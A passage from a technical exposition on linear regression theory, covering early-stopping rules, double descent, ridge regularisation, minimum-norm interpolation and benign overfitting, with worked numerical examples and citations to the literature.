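The formula approximates the average error on one left-out observation without refitting. Another rule stops when the residuals look most like white noise. In the GMRES tests, it did only slightly worse than the discrepancy principle.

The usual method in machine learning is to hold out some examples as validation data and stop when the error on them stops falling. This does not require knowing the noise level, and it measures prediction error directly. But when d exceeds n, each held-out example removes a dimension from the row space, so the weights can no longer move toward w* in that direction. A small validation set also gives a noisy estimate of the error, so its minimum can easily fall at the wrong step.

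### Stopping a solver that uses one row at a time

The discrepancy principle requires the residuals of all n examples, and computing them takes about as much computation as n steps of SGD. Jahn and Jin (2020), in *On the Discrepancy Principle for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, suggest checking once per pass through the data. They prove that, with shrinking step sizes, the rule stops within a bounded number of steps with probability approaching 1 as the noise goes to zero. They also prove that the stopped weights converge, but they give no rate, and the proof assumes that the stopping time is independent of the weights, which requires running SGD twice. In their experiments a single run was just as accurate.

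Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, prove a guarantee for SGD with a constant step size. After T steps, the unfitted signal has shrunk like T^(-r), where r measures how strongly w* concentrates on the directions with large singular values, and the noise error has grown like √T. The ideal stopping time balances the two and therefore depends on r. Without knowing r, the discrepancy principle matches the order of both the error at the ideal time and, in expectation, the number of steps. The theorem requires singular values that decay fast enough, a w* that is not too concentrated, and a known bound on the noise.

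It also requires a larger safety factor. The random draws add error in proportion to the current residual, which keeps the squared residual above the level of the unfitted noise by a factor of up to about 1/(1 - ν). Here

ν = (η/2) Σ_j μ_j^2 s_j^2 / n,

and μ_j^2 is n times the largest squared entry of u_j. It equals 1 if u_j is spread evenly over the examples. The theorem needs ν ≤ 1/4 and C > 1/(1 - ν). In the example ν equals η, so a step size of 1/4 calls for a safety factor above 4/3. Kaczmarz's method has η = 1/2 there and falls outside the theorem. This is true in general, because the condition on ν implies that η||x_i||^2 is at most 1/2 for every example, and a full projection has 1.

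Jahn and colleagues found that, with a safety factor barely above 1, the rule could stop much later or not at all within their simulations. If the rows are independent, the residual eventually goes to zero, so the rule must stop, but possibly long after the best iteration.

*A twin error gauge for Kaczmarz's iterations* (van Lith, Hansen and Hochstenbach, 2019) describes a further problem with Kaczmarz's method. For Landweber's iteration, the error curve is so flat near its minimum that stopping a few hundred iterations early or late often makes little difference. Kaczmarz's method is faster, so the range of good stopping times is narrow. In the example with labels (1, 2), the squared distance to w* is 0.17 after one step, when the solver has used only the correct label, and 0.54 after the next. The corrected rules also need f_t, and estimating it takes a second Kaczmarz run on random data.

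Van Lith and colleagues use that second run differently. They sweep down through the rows in one run and up in the other, stop when the two sets of weights are closest, and return their average. The method needs no assumption about the noise. In most of their tests, the average had a smaller error than ordinary Kaczmarz stopped at its best iterate, because the errors of the two runs partly cancel. In overparameterised regression with independent rows, however, both runs converge to w+, so the distance between them goes to zero and the method depends on finding an earlier, local minimum.

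### One step on a random block

A solver can also obtain a ridge-like effect from a single step, if it works on a small random part of the problem. Suppose it forms k random combinations of the n equations and moves from zero to the nearest weights that satisfy all k. These are the minimum-norm solution of the smaller system. Dereziński, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Precise expressions for random projections*, show that their average over the random combinations is close to the ridge solution for the full data with penalty 1/γ, where γ solves

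Σ_i γ s_i^2 / (γ s_i^2 + 1) = k.

The terms in the sum are the ridge fractions for that penalty. They add up to k because the step projects w+ onto a random subspace of dimension k, and the average fractions of the projection add up to its dimension. Larger blocks give a larger γ and a smaller penalty.

In the example with k = 1, the equation gives γ = 1/√3, so the penalty is √3 and the fractions are 0.634 and 0.366. These fractions are the exact averages in this example when the combinations have independent Gaussian coefficients. In general the formula is an approximation with a relative error of order 1/√r, where r = ||X||_F^2 / s_1^2 is the stable rank. The theorem assumes that k is smaller than r and that the coefficients are independent with mean zero and light tails.

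This result does not cover blocks of k rows drawn at random from the data. In the example, a Kaczmarz step on one random row has average fractions of 0.75 and 0.25, which no single ridge penalty matches because the first would need λ = 1 and the second λ = 3. Dereziński and colleagues mention a sampling scheme that favours dissimilar rows, for which earlier work had found analogous formulas, but drawing such blocks takes considerably more computation.

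The equivalence also holds only on average. The weights from any single run fit its k combined equations exactly, including the noise, and lie in a k-dimensional subspace that changes from run to run. Each further step with new random combinations multiplies the average unfitted fraction along v_i by about 1/(1 + γ s_i^2). In the example, two steps raise the average fitted fractions to 0.866 and 0.598, and with more steps the weights approach w+.

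## How well the minimum-norm solution predicts

A solver that starts at zero and runs to convergence returns w+. With labels y = Xw* + ε, the formula for w+ gives

w+ - w* = X^T (X X^T)^-1 ε - z*,

where z* is the null-space part of the true weights, which w+ replaces with zero. The term with ε is the change in the weights that fits the label noise exactly. Noise has mean zero, so the two terms do not interact on average, and the expected excess risk for a given X is

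z* · Σz* + σ^2 [(v_1 · Σv_1)/s_1^2 + ... + (v_n · Σv_n)/s_n^2].

Hastie and colleagues use this split of the loss into bias, which comes from z*, and variance, which comes from the noise. The factor v_i · Σv_i is the variance of a new input along v_i.

In the running example, with uncorrelated features of variance 1 and w* = (0, 0, 1), the excess risk of 1/3 found earlier for exact labels is the bias. Label noise adds a variance of 4σ^2/3. More precise labels reduce the variance but leave the bias at 1/3, because the data have no component along (1, 1, -1). With at least as many examples as features and independent columns, the null space contains only the zero vector, so the excess risk comes entirely from variance.

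### Features with equal variance

Bias and variance depend on the particular X. To find typical values, Hastie and colleagues let n and d grow together with a fixed ratio g = d/n. In the simplest case, called isotropic, the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Σ is then the identity matrix, and the true weights w* affect these typical values only through their squared length r^2 = ||w*||^2.

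For Gaussian features, the row space is an n-dimensional subspace with a uniformly random orientation, so on average it contains a fraction n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. The null space contains the rest, so the average bias is r^2(1 - n/d) = r^2(1 - 1/g).

The variance is σ^2 times the sum of the diagonal entries of (X X^T)^-1. The ith entry equals 1/D_i^2, where D_i is the distance from the input x_i to the span of the other n - 1 inputs. That span leaves d - n + 1 dimensions free, so D_i^2 is a sum of d - n + 1 independent squared standard normal variables. The average of its reciprocal is 1/(d - n - 1) when d exceeds n + 1. The variance is therefore σ^2 n/(d - n - 1) on average, which tends to σ^2/(g - 1). For g above 1, the excess risk of w+ tends to

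r^2 (1 - 1/g) + σ^2/(g - 1).

For g below 1, where w+ is the ordinary least-squares solution, the limit is σ^2 g/(1 - g).

Hastie and colleagues prove these limits for any independent, identically distributed features with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four. They prove the same limits for the outputs of a one-layer neural network with random weights, if the activation function has no linear part and w* has no preferred direction. Equal variances are still a strong assumption. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026), which proves the Gaussian case, acknowledges that such white-noise features often have little practical use.

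With r^2 = 4 and σ^2 = 1, the formulas give:

| g = d/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared norm of w+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.7 | 0.51 |

Predicting zero for every input has an excess risk of r^2 = 4. Among overparameterised fits, w+ has a lower excess risk than this only when g exceeds 4/3, and its excess risk is lowest at g = 2. If the noise variance is at least r^2, w+ does no better than predicting zero at any g above 1.

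### The peak and the second descent

The peak at d = n comes from the variance. When d is close to n, each input has few dimensions outside the span of the others, so some distances D_i, and with them the smallest singular value of X, are close to zero. Fitting the noise then takes very large weights. Each extra feature adds 1 to the average of D_i^2, which reduces the weights needed to fit the noise. Without noise, the isotropic risk has no peak. It is zero up to g = 1 and then rises as r^2(1 - 1/g).

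Belkin and co-authors introduced the name "double descent" to machine learning for a test error that falls, rises to a peak near d = n and falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon back at least three decades, to work by Opper.

The table shows a second descent but no first one. Suppose there are 100 examples and 50 features that carry all the signal. Least squares on those 50 features has an excess risk of about 1. Adding 60 irrelevant features raises the risk to about 10. Adding 150 instead gives about 3, and adding 950 gives 3.7, both still well above the risk of the small model. The extra features spread the noise over more weights, but they also shrink the share of w* that the row space contains.

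The same numbers apply when the number of features stays at 1,000 and the number of examples grows. The excess risk is about 3.7 with 100 examples, 3 with 500 and 10.4 with 909, and it drops to 1 only at 2,000. Between 500 and 1,000 examples, more data make the predictions of w+ worse.

### When the extra features carry signal

Usually nobody knows which features matter, and leaving some out loses signal. Hastie and colleagues model this by letting the d observed features account for a fraction κ of r^2. The missing features are independent of the observed ones, so their contribution to the labels acts as additional noise. For g above 1 the risk tends to

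r^2(1 - κ) + r^2 κ(1 - 1/g) + (σ^2 + r^2(1 - κ))/(g - 1).

Adding features now raises κ, which can lower both the missing signal and the variance. The effect on risk depends on how fast κ grows. With r^2 = 4 and σ^2 = 1 again, suppose first that the missing share 1 - κ falls as (1 + g)^-5. The risk drops from 4 with no features to 1.9 at g = 0.4, diverges at g = 1 and falls again to about 3.0 near g = 2. This is the full double descent, but the risk is still lower at g = 0.4 than at the second minimum.

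If the missing share falls only as 1/(1 + g), every model with fewer features than examples does worse than predicting zero. The risk is 5 at g = 2 and reaches its lowest value, about 3.74, near g = 6. The best model is now heavily overparameterised, but its risk is only about 6% lower than that of predicting zero.

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) links the second descent to problems with many features that are individually too weak to choose among sensibly. It contrasts these with problems where "prescient" selection includes the most useful features first, as in scientific work with carefully designed measurements.

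### When tuned ridge regression removes the peak

A ridge penalty limits the weights that noise can produce along directions with small singular values, so it should lower the peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with isotropic Gaussian features the right penalty removes it entirely. That penalty is λ = dσ^2/r^2, whatever the number of examples, and the expected excess risk becomes the average over X of

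σ^2/(s_1^2 + λ) + ... + σ^2/(s_d^2 + λ),

where s_i = 0 for the null-space directions. Adding a row to X never lowers any singular value, so no term can grow, and more data never hurt on average. The theorem holds for every finite n and d and for every w*. Any larger fixed penalty also gives a risk that never rises with n, though a higher one.

For r^2 = 4 and σ^2 = 1, the tuned penalty is d/4, and the limiting risk from Hastie and colleagues' formula is:

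| g = d/n | w+ | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1.1 | 10.4 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 3.69 |

In this setting, tuned ridge has lower risk than w+ at every ratio, but the difference is negligible at g = 10 because nearly all the risk there is bias from the null space, which the ridge penalty cannot reduce.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for model size. If each model uses a random d-dimensional projection of a larger isotropic input, the risk of tuned ridge never rises with d. They also construct a counterexample, with non-Gaussian features and noise whose level varies with the input, in which more data make even tuned ridge worse. For Gaussian features with unequal variances, they prove that a penalty built from Σ removes the peak in risk as the number of examples grows, and they conjecture that the ordinary ridge penalty does too.

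The best penalty depends on σ^2 and r^2, which are unknown in practice. Leave-one-out cross-validation can replace them: it predicts each example from a fit to all the others and picks the penalty with the smallest average squared error. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features and a w* with no preferred direction, this choice has the same limiting risk as the best penalty. The method also works for w+ itself, whose training error is always zero. The error on example i when the solver leaves it out is

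a_i / [(X X^T)^-1]_ii, with a = (X X^T)^-1 y,

so one matrix inverse gives all n errors. In the example with y = (1, 2), a is (0, 1) and both diagonal entries are 2/3, so the errors are 0 and 3/2. Refitting confirms them: the minimum-norm fit to the first example alone is (1/2, 0, 1/2), which predicts 1/2 for the second example instead of 2.

### The starting point sets the bias

Gradient descent keeps the null-space part of its start w_0, so the error contains the null-space part of w_0 - w* in place of -z*, and the noise term does not change. For isotropic Gaussian features and a start chosen without looking at the training data, the average bias is

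(1 - n/d) ||w_0 - w*||^2.

Starting the solver from zero amounts to guessing that w* is near zero. At g = 2 with r^2 = 4 and σ^2 = 1, the excess risk is 3 when starting from zero, 1 from w*, 9 from -w*, and 5 on average from a point of norm 2 in a random direction. The training error reaches zero in all four cases.

For isotropic features, no perfect fit can predict better than the run that starts at w*. Any perfect fit w satisfies X(w - w*) = ε, and the shortest such w - w* is X^T (X X^T)^-1 ε, the noise term of w+. Fitting the noise exactly therefore adds an error of at least the variance σ^2/(g - 1). Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, give the corresponding formula for unequal variances. They treat the best perfect fit as a purely theoretical device, since computing it requires w* and ε.

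If nothing is known about where w* lies, zero is a reasonable choice. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) compare perfect fits that minimise some convex function summed over the individual weights. For isotropic features and true weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, they prove that w+ has the lowest limiting risk of these fits. Other perfect fits can have lower risk when the true weights are sparse or the variances are unequal.

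Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, prove a matching lemma. They add to w+ the null-space part of a random vector z, which has a fixed length ρ and a uniformly random direction. For isotropic Gaussian features, the excess risk of the resulting perfect fit tends to

(1 - n/d)(||w*||^2 + ρ^2) + σ^2/(g - 1).

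The proof uses the bias formula above, which gives (1 - n/d)||w* - z||^2 when z is the start. A random direction is on average perpendicular to w*, so moving away from w+ increases the risk by the expected squared length of the move, (1 - n/d)ρ^2.

Muscarnera and colleagues conclude that training should continue after the perfect fit to reduce the norm. The gradient of the training loss never changes the null-space part of the weights, so they switch on weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, plain gradient descent needs on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to remove the null-space part, and their momentum method needs on the order of 1/√(ηλ). For ηλ = 0.0001, momentum reduces the number of steps from roughly 10,000 to roughly 100.

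The lemma supports this only as an average over directions. If the starting point is close to w*, its null-space part contains useful information about w*, and weight decay erases it. In the example with g = 2, applying weight decay after starting at w* would raise the excess risk from 1 to about 3.

### Does a small norm explain good prediction?

Of all the perfect fits, w+ has the smallest norm, which might explain why it predicts well when it does. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea using kernel regression on two image benchmarks. They solved Ka = y directly, where K is the kernel matrix of the training images, which gives the minimum-norm perfect fit without any iterations. For the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the matrix took up 30 gigabytes and the solution took less than three minutes on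 a 24-core machine.

CIFAR-10, the other benchmark, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, so guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The results, now of historical interest, were:

| Data | Features | Penalty | Test error | Norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no preprocessing | none | 1.2% | about 220 |
| MNIST | Gabor wavelets | none | 0.6% | about 390 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian kernel on pixels | none | 46% | not given |
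| CIFAR-10 | 32,000 random filters | none | 17% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 32,000 random filters | ridge | 15% | not given |

A ridge penalty did not improve either MNIST result. On CIFAR-10, the minimum-norm fit with random filters came close to the 14% error rate of a small convolutional network trained without explicit regularisation in the same paper.

On MNIST, the wavelet features almost doubled the norm and halved the error. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the minimum norm does not predict how well a model does on new data. But the experiment compares two different sets of features, and the norm depends on the units of the features. It is therefore good evidence against ranking models by raw norm, but it does not address how to choose among perfect fits that use the same features.

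The isotropic formula shows the same thing without any change of units. In the table above, as g rises from 2 to 10, the squared norm of w+ falls from 3 to 0.51 while the excess risk rises from 3 to 3.7. The norm is small at g = 10 because most of w* lies outside the row space.

For a fixed set of features, the norm is more informative. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct perfect fits that predict badly, for instance by also fitting random labels on the test images, and that these have much larger norms than w+. When Muscarnera and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights of neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the test loss grew roughly as the cube of the final norm. In their small language models, however, the widely used optimiser Adam could reach a lower norm than their own method and still have a worse validation loss.

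Zhang and colleagues argued that existing learning theory could not account for models that fit their training data exactly and still predict well. Belkin objects that this did not rule out every classical explanation. Some bounds on the test error depend on the training data, and these can still be informative for a perfect fit if the labels contain little noise. In Belkin's judgement, later experiments with kernel machines made such explanations "implausible, if not outright impossible". Noisy labels are hard for these bounds to handle because even the best predictor then makes errors on new data, so a bound on the test error of a perfect fit must be at least as large as the best predictor's error and still below the error rate of guessing.

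The isotropic formula does not explain the kernel results either. A Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so g is infinite and the formula gives an excess risk of r^2, the same as predicting zero. But the fit classified more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its features must have very unequal variances, with much of the signal in the high-variance directions. Ridge did not help on MNIST, possibly because the labels contain little noise and the ideal penalty dσ^2/r^2 shrinks with σ^2. The kernel's many weak directions may also already act as a penalty on the strong ones.

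## When fitting noisy labels exactly does little harm

When the features have equal variance, the minimum-norm solution w+ fits the labels exactly but uses large weights to fit the noise, loses part of the signal to the null space, or both. Both effects can be small when the variances are very unequal, because a few high-variance features can then represent the signal while a huge number of low-variance features fit the noise.

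Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk of a perfect fit to noisy labels goes to zero as the number of examples grows. For w+, they showed that this depends mainly on the eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ... of the feature covariance Σ, which are the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. Rotating the axes to these directions doesn't change norms or predictions, so we can treat the features as uncorrelated, with variances λ_i.

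### How weak features act as a ridge penalty

Call the first k features strong and the others weak, and let X_S and X_W be the corresponding columns of X. The matrix in the formula for w+ then splits into two parts,

X X^T = X_S X_S^T + X_W X_W^T.

Each entry of X_W X_W^T is the dot product of the weak parts of two inputs. On the diagonal, where an input meets itself, the average is the total weak variance

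A = λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + ... + λ_d.

Off the diagonal, the average is zero and the typical size is the square root of the sum of the squared weak eigenvalues. With many weak features of similar variance, this is tiny compared with A, and X_W X_W^T is close to A times the identity matrix. The strong part of w+ is therefore approximately

X_S^T (X_S X_S^T + A I)^-1 y,

which is the ridge solution on the strong features alone with penalty A. Along a strong direction, X_S^T X_S is about nλ_i, so the weight shrinks by the factor λ_i / (λ_i + A/n). The quantity A/n is the effective ridge.

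The weak features exactly fit the residuals that a ridge solution leaves. In these features, a new input is almost perpendicular to every training input, so the weights that fit the residuals hardly affect its prediction.

*Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) adds an explicit penalty λ to the implicit penalty A, so the strong features face a total penalty of λ + A. Choosing λ between 0 and A at most doubles this total, which changes the paper's error bounds only by constant factors.

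### A hundred examples and 100,005 features

Suppose there are n = 100 examples, five features with variance 1 and 100,000 weak features with variance 0.0001. The weak variances add up to A = 10, and the dot product of the weak parts of two different examples is typically about 0.03. If the features are Gaussian, all 100 eigenvalues of X_W X_W^T lie between roughly 9.4 and 10.6. The effective ridge is 10/100 = 0.1, so the strong weights shrink to 1/1.1, or about 91%, of their true values, and the weak weights shrink to about 0.1% of theirs.

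The noise costs about σ^2/n for each strong feature, as in ordinary regression, which makes 0.05σ^2 for all five. The weak features receive weights of about X_W^T ε / A. Weak feature j then has a mean squared weight of nλ_j σ^2 / A^2, which adds λ_j times that amount to the excess risk. Summed over the weak features, this is

σ^2 n (λ_(k+1)^2 + ... + λ_d^2) / A^2 = 0.001σ^2.

The total variance is thus about 0.051σ^2, up to a constant factor.

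Suppose w* lies entirely in the strong features, with squared length 4, and σ^2 = 1. Shrinking the weights by 9% then adds a bias of about 0.03, so the excess risk is about 0.08, compared with 4 for predicting zero. Least squares on the five strong features has an excess risk of about 0.05, but it requires knowing in advance which five features matter.

The noise remains in the weights, where it accounts for about 9.5 of w+'s squared norm of about 13. Nearly all of that 9.5 is in directions where new inputs barely vary.

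### The two effective ranks

Bartlett and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem that finds the split between strong and weak features itself. It uses two measures of how many weak directions there are:

r_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + ...) / λ_(k+1),

R_k = (λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + ...)^2 / (λ_(k+1)^2 + λ_(k+2)^2 + ...).

If all the weak eigenvalues are equal, both ranks equal the number of weak features. Otherwise r_k is smaller than R_k, because one large eigenvalue can greatly reduce it. With one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01, r_0 is 101 and R_0 is about 5,100.

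The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b > 1 is a constant that depends only on how heavy the tails of the feature distribution are. From k* onwards, the weak features are numerous enough for X_W X_W^T to behave like a multiple of the identity. If k* is smaller than a fixed fraction of n, the variance is of order

σ^2 (k*/n + n/R_k*).

This is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constants. If k* is larger than that fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a fixed multiple of σ^2. In the example, r_0 to r_4 fall from 15 to 11, well below n, and r_5 is 100,000. So k* = 5 for any b up to 1,000, and the formula gives 0.05 + 0.001.

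R_k can't exceed the number of weak features, so the variance can vanish only if d grows much faster than n. For the bias, Bartlett and colleagues also require r_0/n to go to zero when λ_1 = 1. Their bias bound is loose for the example, at about 0.39 ||w*||^2 before constants. Tsigler and Bartlett's bound adds two terms,

(A/n)^2 Σ_(i≤k) (w*_i)^2 / λ_i + Σ_(i>k) λ_i (w*_i)^2.

Shrinking the strong weights adds an error of 0.01 ||w*||^2 in the example. w+ also loses almost all of any signal in the weak features, so a spectrum can be ideal for hiding noise and still be useless for a problem whose signal lies in the weak directions.

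The effective ridge can also be too large for a given problem. In the example, with the same w* and σ^2 = 1, an explicit penalty of -5 cancels half of the effective ridge and reduces the excess risk from about 0.08 to about 0.06. Tsigler and Bartlett give conditions under which negative penalties help.

Gaussian data allow a bound that rests directly on the norm, which bears on the question of whether a small norm explains good prediction. The proof in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) first shows that w+ has a norm of at most about

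||w*|| + σ √(n/A).

It then bounds the error of every perfect fit whose norm is no larger than that. If the weak features have a large enough effective rank, the expected squared error on new data, including the noise variance σ^2, is at most about (σ + ||w*|| √(A/n))^2. In the example the bound is 2.7 and the actual error is about 1.08. But the bound tends to σ^2 as the effective ridge goes to zero, so on such a spectrum any perfect fit with a norm near the minimum predicts well.

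### Benign, tempered and catastrophic spectra

Whether overfitting is benign depends on what happens as n grows, so a single set of eigenvalues can't be benign by itself. The example becomes benign if the number of weak features grows with n and the variance of each shrinks, for instance with n^2 weak features of variance n^(-1.5) each. At n = 100, the effective ridge is 0.1 and the variance due to label noise is about 0.06σ^2. At n = 10,000, they fall to 0.01 and about 0.0006σ^2.

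If the feature distribution stays fixed while n grows, the variance vanishes for far fewer spectra. For the power law λ_i = i^(-α) with α > 1, the eigenvalues beyond k add up to about k^(1-α)/(α - 1), so r_k is about k/(α - 1). This reaches bn only when k is about (α - 1)bn, so k*/n stays constant and the variance does not vanish.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, worked out where it settles. They call overfitting tempered if the test error converges to a finite value above the optimum, and catastrophic if it goes to infinity. Their starting point is an approximation from statistical physics, which finds the number κ that solves

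Σ_i λ_i / (λ_i + κ) = n.

Here κ is a more precise version of the effective ridge, and L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ) is the fraction of the true weight i that w+ recovers on average. The expected squared error on new data is approximately

[σ^2 + Σ_i (1 - L_i)^2 λ_i (w*_i)^2] × n / (n - Σ_i L_i^2).

For the example, κ is 0.105 and the last factor is 1.044, so the variance is 0.044σ^2 and the excess risk with the w* above is 0.081. With equal variances, the formula gives the isotropic limit of Hastie and colleagues. For the power law, the squared fractions add up to (1 - 1/α)n, so the last factor is α and the error tends to ασ^2.

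| Eigenvalues λ_i (fixed as n grows) | Class | Limit of the excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log^β(i + 1)), β > 1 | benign | 0 |
| i^(-α), α > 1 | tempered | (α - 1)σ^2 |
| i^(-log i), or faster decay | catastrophic | infinite |

The benign row is a narrow case because the eigenvalues decay only just fast enough to have a finite sum. The excess risk also falls very slowly. With β = 2, k* is of order n/log n, so the excess risk falls like σ^2/log n, and halving it requires roughly squaring the number of examples.

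Catastrophic spectra have too few directions to spread the noise over. If λ_i = 2^(-i), then r_k = 2 for every k, so k* does not exist. For any number of examples n, the (n+1)th direction has as much variance as all later ones together, which puts the solver in much the same position as at the double descent peak. Bartlett and colleagues show that a small amount of independent noise in the features can make such a spectrum benign. If the noise adds a constant ε to each of the first p eigenvalues of an exponentially decaying spectrum, the result is benign when p grows faster than n and the total added variance εp tends to zero relative to n, but not exponentially fast.

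Many common kernels fall into the other two classes. With inputs of dimension m, the Laplace kernel has eigenvalues that decay like i^(-(m+1)/m), so its limiting excess risk is about σ^2/m. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues decay nearly exponentially, and it is catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues checked this by fitting pure noise on a sphere. The Gaussian kernel's error eventually diverged as n grew, but this took more examples in higher dimensions, so a finite dataset may not show it. They knew of no standard kernel whose eigenvalues decay slowly enough in a fixed dimension to be benign. Their theorem relies on an approximation that they do not prove, but its prediction of ασ^2 matched simulations with 1,024 examples.

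Any fixed ridge penalty makes all these cases benign, and a tiny one is often enough. In an example from Tsigler and Bartlett, the eigenvalues are e^(-γi) with γ = n^(-1/3), and the penalty is about n exp(-n^(1/3)). At n = 1,000, the penalty is about 0.045 and the variance is of order 0.11σ^2.

Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained image classifiers on data with randomly flipped labels. As n grew, the error of networks trained to a perfect fit levelled off at a value that was higher when more labels were flipped, while the error of networks stopped early approached zero. In a regression experiment, the error on new data was close to optimal early in training and rose once the training error had fallen below the noise level.

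### Assumptions about the features

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues requires the rotated features to be independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as for a Gaussian. It also requires the average label to be a linear function of the features. Bartlett and colleagues note that the linear approximations of wide neural networks break the independence assumption, because all their features are functions of the same input.

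Tsigler and Bartlett prove their upper bounds without assuming independence. The bounds require sub-Gaussian inputs and eigenvalues of X_W X_W^T (plus any explicit penalty) that are all of similar size. One way to ensure similar eigenvalues is to assume that the weak part of an input is rarely much shorter than usual. The upper bounds therefore cover kernels with dependent features, such as polynomial kernels on bounded data, although the matching lower bounds on the variance still assume independence. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a weak small-ball condition, which limits how often the inputs can be nearly zero along a direction, and keeps the same effective ranks.

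### Shamir's objection

The assumption of a linear average label is harder to remove. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, shows what can happen without it. Suppose the weak parts of the inputs are perpendicular but differ in length, and let D_i be the squared length for example i. The matrix X_W X_W^T is then diagonal with entries D_i, and the strong part of w+ minimises

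Σ_i (y_i - x_i,S · w)^2 / D_i + ||w||^2,

where x_i,S is the strong part of input i. An example with a long weak part counts for less, because small weights on its weak features are enough to remove its residual. If the average label is linear in the strong features, the weighting does no harm, since every weighting leads to the same w* as n grows. If the relationship is curved, different weightings lead to different linear predictors, and only the equal weighting leads to the best one.

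In Shamir's counterexample, one strong feature x_1 is uniform on an interval around zero, and the label is exp(x_1). The weak features are independent Gaussian numbers multiplied by √(y/(d - 1)), so the weak part of an input is longer when its label is larger. For the interval from -1 to 1, the best linear predictor gives x_1 a weight of 1.10 and has a mean squared error of 1.41. The weight that w+ gives x_1 converges to 0, so the error of w+ tends to 1.81, the same as predicting zero for every input. We could not predict this failure from the covariance spectrum, since the weak features are numerous and have equal variances.

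The counterexample depends on both the curved relationship and the lengths of the weak parts. If the lengths are nearly equal, or vary independently of the strong features and the labels, the weights cancel on average and w+ approaches the best linear predictor even when the relationship is curved. Independent sub-Gaussian features give nearly equal lengths, because each length averages over many weak features. Shamir's objection therefore applies to data where the length of the weak part is related to the part of the label that the linear model misses. Shamir argues that in real problems the average label is rarely an exactly linear function of the features.

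A second argument from the same paper does not depend on the lengths. A perfect fit minimises the squared error on the training data, as well as the absolute error and every other loss that is zero only at the label. These losses generally have different best predictions on new data. With skewed noise, for example, the best prediction is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. The same w+ cannot be near-optimal for both, so benign overfitting under one loss rules it out under the other.

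### Other norms

Theorems from 2026 extend benign overfitting to perfect fits that minimise a norm other than the Euclidean one. The ℓ_p norm of w, (Σ |w_i|^p)^(1/p), is the Euclidean norm at p = 2, the sum of the absolute weights at p = 1 and the largest absolute weight at p = ∞. Earlier proofs relied on Gaussian features because the solution has no closed formula. In *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, Kur and Bizeul (2026) gave what they believe is the first proof for sub-Gaussian features and a norm that does not come from a dot product.

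Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, cover every p above 1, including p = ∞, for independent sub-Gaussian features. Suppose k strong features carry the signal and m weak features have variance s^2 each, and let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. Apart from logarithms, overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n and

s^2 m^(2/q) k^max(2/p - 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/q, 1),

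where ≪ means that the ratio goes to zero. At p = 2 this says that the effective ridge s^2 m/n goes to zero and that there are far more weak features than examples, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. For the example with 100 examples and 100,005 features, the two sides are:

| p | Left side (should be far below 100) | Right side (should be far above 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.003 | 8 |
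| 1.5 | 0.4 | 2,150 |
| 2 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 460 | 100,000 |
| ∞ | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

With p close to 1, the solution concentrates the noise on fewer features, so many more weak features must be available. With large p, spreading weight over the weak features adds so little to the norm that the solution uses them to fit the signal too, and the strong weights shrink towards zero. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

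In their proof, Barzilai and Shamir fix the strong weights and let z be the residuals that the weak features still have to fit. They show that the smallest ℓ_p norm of weak weights that fit z is close to ||z|| / (s m^(1/q)), up to a constant that depends on p. This estimate is proportional to the Euclidean length of z whatever p is, because sums over many examples are approximately Gaussian. Choosing the strong weights to keep the total norm small is therefore nearly the same as choosing them by least squares.

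Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, weaken the assumptions on the data further. For norms between ℓ_1 and ℓ_2, excluding ℓ_1 itself, they require independent features with finitely many bounded moments, slightly more than four in the Euclidean case and slightly more than six for ℓ_1.5. The noise needs four. Their variance condition says that n must be small compared with

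(Σ λ_i^(q/2))^2 / Σ λ_i^q,

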